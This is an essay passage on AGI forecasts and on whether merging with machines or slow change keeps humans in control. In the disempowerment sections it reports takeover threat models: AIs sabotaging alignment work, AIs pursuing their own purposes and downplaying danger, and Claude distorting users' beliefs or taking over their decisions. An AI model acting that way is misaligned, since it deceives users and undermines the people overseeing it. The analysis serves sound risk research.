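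In January 2025 Brooks added another rule, which says he may discount a product that appears to do something sooner than he predicted if people are helping behind the scenes. His main example is Waymo. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo already sells a very similar service, so the prediction's score depends on whether the use of remote helpers disqualifies it.

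The rule has a sound basis, since companies had promised cars that needed no human help. Brooks says his own company's warehouse robots work without remote operators. But he introduced the rule seven years after making the predictions, and it can only improve his score. He waived it for one prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He expects to be right about that anyway, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026.

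### What Brooks missed about language models

The 2018 list covers software much less. Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone was already working on it. He says large language models fulfilled this prediction, because they grew out of a 2017 paper and became famous in 2023. He admits that he did not foresee that it would be language models, and that he was lucky with the date.

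Even the success is doubtful, because in the same review Brooks describes language models as deep networks with many more layers, which makes them a kind of deep learning rather than something beyond it.

Brooks also predicted a conversational agent that could keep track of long-term context without falling into repetitive patterns, in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and in use in 2025. In January 2024 he gave himself credit for half of this, because ChatGPT avoided recognizable patterns in conversation but had no lasting memory. In January 2026 he conceded that he had been too optimistic. He also wrote that more training doesn't necessarily improve language models, and that the useful work lay in restricting what they can do. Over the next ten months, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell at the fastest rate the company had recorded.

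### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on one person's judgment, but the best-known one is already out of date. AI Impacts ran it in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023) and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the corresponding year was 2060.

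The same survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be better at every occupation too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap of about 69 years as an effect of wording. Both questions cover physical work and are about what machines will be able to do, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the difference. Perhaps people thought of test questions when asked about tasks and of jobs like nursing and roofing when asked about occupations.

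Turning the answers into a date also takes judgment. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst must fit a curve to each person's points and then choose how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

### Recent forecasts of software progress

AI researchers have since greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

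Todd also checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
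| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so this conclusion favors his view, but his own forecasts were also among those that missed.

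Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted progress in 2025 about equally well. A good short-term record therefore doesn't show whose long-term forecast is right.

### The newest expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes both experts and superforecasters, about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date was 2050. The definition required AI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

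A panel asked in 2026 about only non-physical work gave a later date than researchers asked in 2023 about all work. The two groups were different people, and the panel's question set a higher bar in one respect, since beating the top tenth of experts is harder than beating ordinary workers. But the panel had underestimated progress on the software benchmarks that Todd checked, which is a reason to suspect that its date of 2050 is too late.

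Another LEAP result shows how easily people can misread a survey. Its report had said that experts gave a "rapid" scenario a 23% chance by 2030. According to a correction noted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Someone could be certain of that and still give the scenario almost no chance of happening, because most of the panel would choose a different scenario.

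Forecasters give lower probabilities to an intelligence explosion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The scenario would require triple the pace of progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was 1.9 times.

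Economic forecasts are even more modest. A team including the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about AI's effects by 2030. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2% or so that official and private forecasters typically predict.

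### The forecasts of late 2026

Many forecasters moved their dates forward after METR's report on Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates dramatically. Its forecasts use two milestones, neither of which requires a body. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

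In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on November 10 that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. In August, even the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

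If AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, as METR guessed, AI alone made progress there about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest comes from their own model, after they discarded every simulated future that didn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up this November. The latest comes from extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods project the same recent acceleration. If the true speed-up was near the bottom of METR's range of estimates, several of the dates would be later.

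The group's record so far is fairly good. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had improved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. They had overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than most forecasters had underestimated it. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

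Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

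Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed the demanding test of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in November. Both men have an interest in making AI sound imminent, but company leaders' forecasts about software have been only slightly too early.

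| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What must exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task, including physical ones | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation, including physical ones | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work | Median of 2050 |
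| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Brooks | January 2018, kept in July 2026 | A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | Not before 2048 |

### Where Brooks and the AI Futures Project disagree

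Brooks and the AI Futures Project disagree less than the table suggests, because they are mostly forecasting different things. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not contradict any of Brooks's open predictions about robots. Such a researcher also would not have to pass through the slow stages of adoption in his four time scales, since it could start work inside the company that built it.

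Brooks and the AI Futures Project disagree about who will do the research. Brooks says he bases his estimates of speed on decades of watching AI and robotics professionally. People did nearly all the research in those decades, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to take it over. They also disagree about how much one can infer about AI's judgment from its success at mathematics and programming. One of the project's methods assumes that AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments, will keep improving at the recent rate. Epoch AI found that AI showed weak judgment on research tasks, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

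The forecasts conflict most clearly over robot hands. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks wrote in 2025 that the dexterity of robots in use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If AI can do research better than the best people in 2027, it will have nine years to work on hands. Brooks could then be right only if physical work, such as collecting data on touch and building better sensors, delayed even superhuman researchers. The prediction will be hard to score because Brooks said in January that dexterity might improve markedly and still be pathetic.

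### What success in one field says about the other

Brooks's record and Todd's show nearly opposite errors. Robots and electric cars fell short of even the forecasts that people called pessimistic, while software exceeded almost everyone's forecasts.

In October 1995, an experimental vehicle called Navlab V drove itself for more than 95% of a trip from Washington, D.C., to San Diego, according to Scientific American. A driverless taxi service did not open to the public until 25 years later. By contrast, AI's score on the FrontierMath test rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later. Passing a test is easier than driving on a street, where a rare mistake can kill someone. But a roboticist's sense of how long the last few percent take may still be badly wrong for software, because a program can practice millions of problems in private, while a car has to meet unusual situations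 on real roads or in good enough simulations.

Brooks's success in forecasting robotics is poor evidence against AGI in software by 2028. It is better evidence about how long software will take to become dependable in places like hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm and software can't practice millions of times.

Success at forecasting software is equally weak evidence that someone can forecast robots. People who extended the trends in benchmark scores did well because there were many scores and the trends continued. Household robots have no comparable record, and Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes provide only one data point. Someone who correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics therefore has little data for predicting the year a robot will help an elderly person out of bed.

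## Arguments over whether merging with machines keeps people in control

Brooks expected people to stay in control however long human-level AI took, because they would be changing too. In his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that "we will always be a step ahead of them", since people would put the technology used to build the machines into their own heads and bodies. His argument needs four premises:

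- Any technology that improves robots can also improve people from the inside.
- People will adopt it widely.
- They will do so before anyone builds a superhuman AI that stands alone.
- A person with the technology inside them will outperform the technology by itself.

Brooks more or less states all of these except the last, which he assumes. Without it, people could adopt every new device, become far more capable than their grandparents and still fall behind. The experiments with ordinary AI tools give little reason to assume it, since people paired with a stronger AI tended to do worse than the AI alone.

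In 2000, Brooks predicted a "moral battleground" in which some cultures would accept these technologies sooner than others, much as organ transplants were routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan. He thought human nature would eventually overcome the resistance. But Japanese surgeons performed the country's first heart transplant in 1968 and did not perform the second until 1999. A delay like that does little harm if robots improve slowly, but if AI passes human level within a few years, a country that hesitates for even one decade misses the whole transition.

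### Musk's and Kurzweil's versions

Elon Musk has argued that a fast enough brain implant would let people communicate with AI at a useful speed. He predicted that an AI communicating at terabits per second would get "bored" waiting for people who manage a few bits, and said, "It's like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). He was more tentative in an earlier remark quoted by Teslarati, saying that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem". In April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Fortune, 2026).

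Musk's own numbers make this hard to believe. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he guessed that implants might reach a megabit per second in five years. Neuralink's first user reached 8 bits per second that year, so this would take 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months. Even then, an AI sending a terabit per second would be a million times faster, and the implant would need almost 12 days to pass on what the AI sent in one second.

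Musk no longer seems to expect people to stay in charge. When The Economist asked him in July 2026 whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he thought it unlikely and compared people's position to that of chimpanzees, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). His answer fits his OpenAI testimony only if symbiosis makes AI kinder to people without keeping them in control. He may mean something like that, since the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes him as saying that symbiosis could produce "an AI that is better for humanity".

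In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part of human intelligence to become by far the larger part, and he still called the result human. IEEE Spectrum quotes his phrase for the final stage, "immortal software-based humans". If a merger multiplies someone's intelligence a billionfold and the brain stays as it was, the brain supplies a billionth of the total. In Kurzweil's view, nobody has lost control, because the machine part is also "us". That makes his version hard to refute, but the whole argument then depends on what "us" means.

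### Can a merged person keep up?

Developers can copy an AI in minutes and redesign it in months, whereas a person takes decades to train and nobody knows how to redesign a brain. An AI built into an implant would be years out of date by the time the device got through medical trials.

Brooks could reply that the implant only has to link the person to an AI in a data center. Developers could update that AI overnight, as the researchers at UC Davis kept replacing the software behind their patient's electrodes. This answers the worry about outdated hardware well, but it doesn't solve the problem of copying. A company can start a thousand copies of an AI, but someone who is awake for 16 hours has only 58 seconds a day to supervise each one, and any copy that works without that supervision is an AI working alone.

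So the artificial part would probably do most of the thinking. The person could still be in control, because directing work takes far less information than doing it. Choosing one plan out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, which a person can supply in roughly a second. Presidents direct governments of millions of people with a few signatures and some short conversations.

This is probably the best argument that a slow brain could stay in charge of a fast machine, but it's a poor argument for implants, since a person can send 10 bits with a phone. The person must also be able to tell whether the AI has described the thousand plans honestly, with or without an implant.

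### Who merges, and whose aims the machine serves

Brooks's conclusion that people will stay "a step ahead" could hold if a few thousand enhanced people outperformed the machines, but his conclusion that there will be no separate "us" to overtake requires nearly everyone to merge. Musk has described Neuralink's aim as a "democratization of intelligence", according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. If about 100 people have brain implants now and the number doubles every year, it would take about 23 years to reach a billion.

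Unequal access might be temporary, since mobile phones also began as luxuries for the rich and reached most of the world within a few decades. That is a fair reply if AI develops as slowly as Brooks expected. If it develops faster, the first people to merge could gain a large advantage and have little reason to share it. Everyone else would then have to worry about enhanced people as well as machines.

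Even if everyone had access to the technology, a fast connection wouldn't give a person and the artificial part the same aims. An AI in a data center keeps running after its user dies, so it doesn't share the user's fate the way a liver does. A more promising argument for merging is that people would do it gradually and reject any system that pulled them in the wrong direction.

That depends on users noticing the pull. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had sent personal messages that the AI wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't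 me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who left feedback might explain that. The study mostly measured potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards. Still, the approval ratings count against the idea that users will reject a harmful partner. An implant that could write to the brain might change what its user wants, which would make the user's approval an even less reliable safeguard.

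If developers learn to make the artificial part share a person's aims, they could presumably build a separate AI that shares them too, so the surgery would add little to safety.

### Schneider on mergers that end the person

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different problem in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, which is that merging with a machine may replace the original person with someone else. Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern of information that survives while the matter in the body changes. Schneider calls this view patternism and tests it by imagining a scanner that copies someone's pattern into a computer and leaves the original unharmed.

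The patient and the copy in the computer now both have the pattern. But they go on to live separate lives, so they can't be the same person, and having the pattern isn't enough to make someone that person. A patternist can add that a person must also follow one continuous path through space and time. But then the copy is someone else, and a version of the procedure that destroyed the brain would kill the patient.

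Replacing the brain gradually avoids the sudden jump, but it doesn't show how much change a person can survive. A large enough change to memory and personality would still break the pattern. Nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness. If they can't, a person's experience might fade away while the body went on talking normally. Schneider's argument is about radical changes like these and isn't a reason to refuse a cochlear implant.

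The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to resist this in 1984. He argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intention, not strict identity. This continuity comes in degrees, and a 70-year-old has only some of it with the child they once were. On that view, leaving a merged successor who carried on one's projects might be nearly as good as surviving.

Parfit's reply helps Brooks only if the successor carries on those projects, which again depends on the aims of the artificial part. Mergers that leave the brain mostly as it was are the least likely to end a person, but also the least likely to help the brain keep up with machines.

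### Slow change and lost influence

A simpler reason Brooks's scenario could be safe is that it is slow. Slow change gives people time to find faults and write laws, and gives more countries and companies time to acquire the technology before one of them dominates. California could bar Waymo from its freeways because driverless cars had arrived city by city.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that slow change can also end in disaster. Much like Brooks, they assume that AI improves step by step and that ordinary economic and social forces spread it. They expect those same forces to remove people's influence, even if no AI tries to seize power.

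People influence large institutions partly through explicit choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because institutions need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

AI could remove the need for people in the economy, government and culture at once. As firms replace workers with cheaper AI, people earn and spend less, which gives firms less reason to provide what they want. A government that taxes AI companies and relies on automated officials and weapons has less to fear from a strike. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and ideas that harm people can spread more easily once a society no longer needs its people to be productive. Rich AI firms can then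 influence laws and culture, which speeds up the replacement of workers.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries instead suggest that a government can share its wealth with citizens while giving them little say in how it rules. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, shows that oil revenue doesn't have to leave citizens poor or with little say.

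People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they start with 95% of the world's wealth, and AI systems use the other 5% for purposes that no person chose. If human wealth grows 5% a year and the rest grows 15%, the shares change as follows.

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 95% |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 88% |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 75% |
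| 30 | 4.3 times | 55% |
| 40 | 7 times | 33% |

The growth rates are invented, but the pattern shows why a slow transition might not keep people in control. The human share never falls by much more than two percentage points in a year, and nobody is poorer than the year before, so people have no obvious moment to object.

### Critics of gradual disempowerment

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. He points out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but this rarely happens because people don't collude. He doesn't expect AIs in China and America to collude either, and thinks cheap, widely owned AI will preserve checks and balances.

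However, the mechanism doesn't involve collusion, since firms that replace their workers independently can still leave them without bargaining power. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because the table depends on the assumption that some wealth escapes human control, and it isn't obvious why that should happen.

Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. They can let it make money unsupervised and still keep the money. Most people might lose their influence, but the leaders of a few states and companies would keep theirs. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power, and guesses that *everyone* losing power while AI is technically aligned is about ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

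He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of superhuman AIs could work on the problem. They would either solve it or deliberately sabotage the work, and sabotage would be an ordinary AI takeover. Since the process is gradual, people could also study it as it happened and respond with AI's help.

But people can keep formal ownership after losing real power. The British monarch still appoints the prime minister but has almost no say in who it is. The monarchy lost that power only after one king was executed in 1649 and another was deposed in 1688, so the example also suggests that people at the top resist. Davidson himself describes how people could lose all power. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, people might come to accept AIs that spend resources on their own purposes, and prefer AIs that play down the danger. Owners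 who objected would use less AI and become a shrinking minority. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people also interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. He adds that people can react to what they expect, as depositors do when a rumor leads them to empty a healthy bank. Society might therefore change abruptly before AI does, which he calls a "social singularity". That would also undermine Brooks's picture of smooth change, because politics could change suddenly even while AI improved in small steps.

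Resistance works only while people can still see the problem and agree on it, so *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the spiral. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have radicalized politics and shifted elections. The experimental evidence for this is weaker. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant change in polarization. That result is only mildly reassuring, because three months is short and current AI can argue with people individually.

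The case that most people could lose influence is much stronger than the case that everyone will. The difference may not matter much for Brooks's claim, because if only a few hundred owners stay ahead of the machines, the people in control are hardly the "we" he meant.

### Telling co-evolution from loss of influence

Heavy dependence on AI isn't enough to show that people are losing influence. Sharma and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want using GPS. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both influence and any realistic way to regain it.

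| What to watch | Healthy co-evolution | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| An institution switches off its AI | It copes, though more slowly | Nobody left can do the work |
| People overrule the AI | The change takes effect and often helps | The decision changes nothing |
| AI replaces wages and the taxes on them | Public services and voting rights hold up | Both decline as governments need people less |
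| Users look back after several months | They still endorse what they did with AI | They regret it but can't stop |
| An AI system causes harm | Rules change before the next few generations arrive | Rules fall further behind each time |

How often people overrule AI is by itself a poor measure of human control, because they would rarely need to overrule a very good AI. Surveys of whether people feel empowered could mislead too. Someone who types one sentence and gets back a finished report may feel more powerful, even though the AI made nearly all the choices in it.

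Most firms still report that AI has had no effect on employment, so the economic part of the mechanism has barely started. Because governments continue to depend on workers, we can't yet use the third row to distinguish the two outcomes. A hospital or tax office could test the first row now by switching off its AI for a week each year and recording what its staff could still do. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did something similar with 13 doctors.
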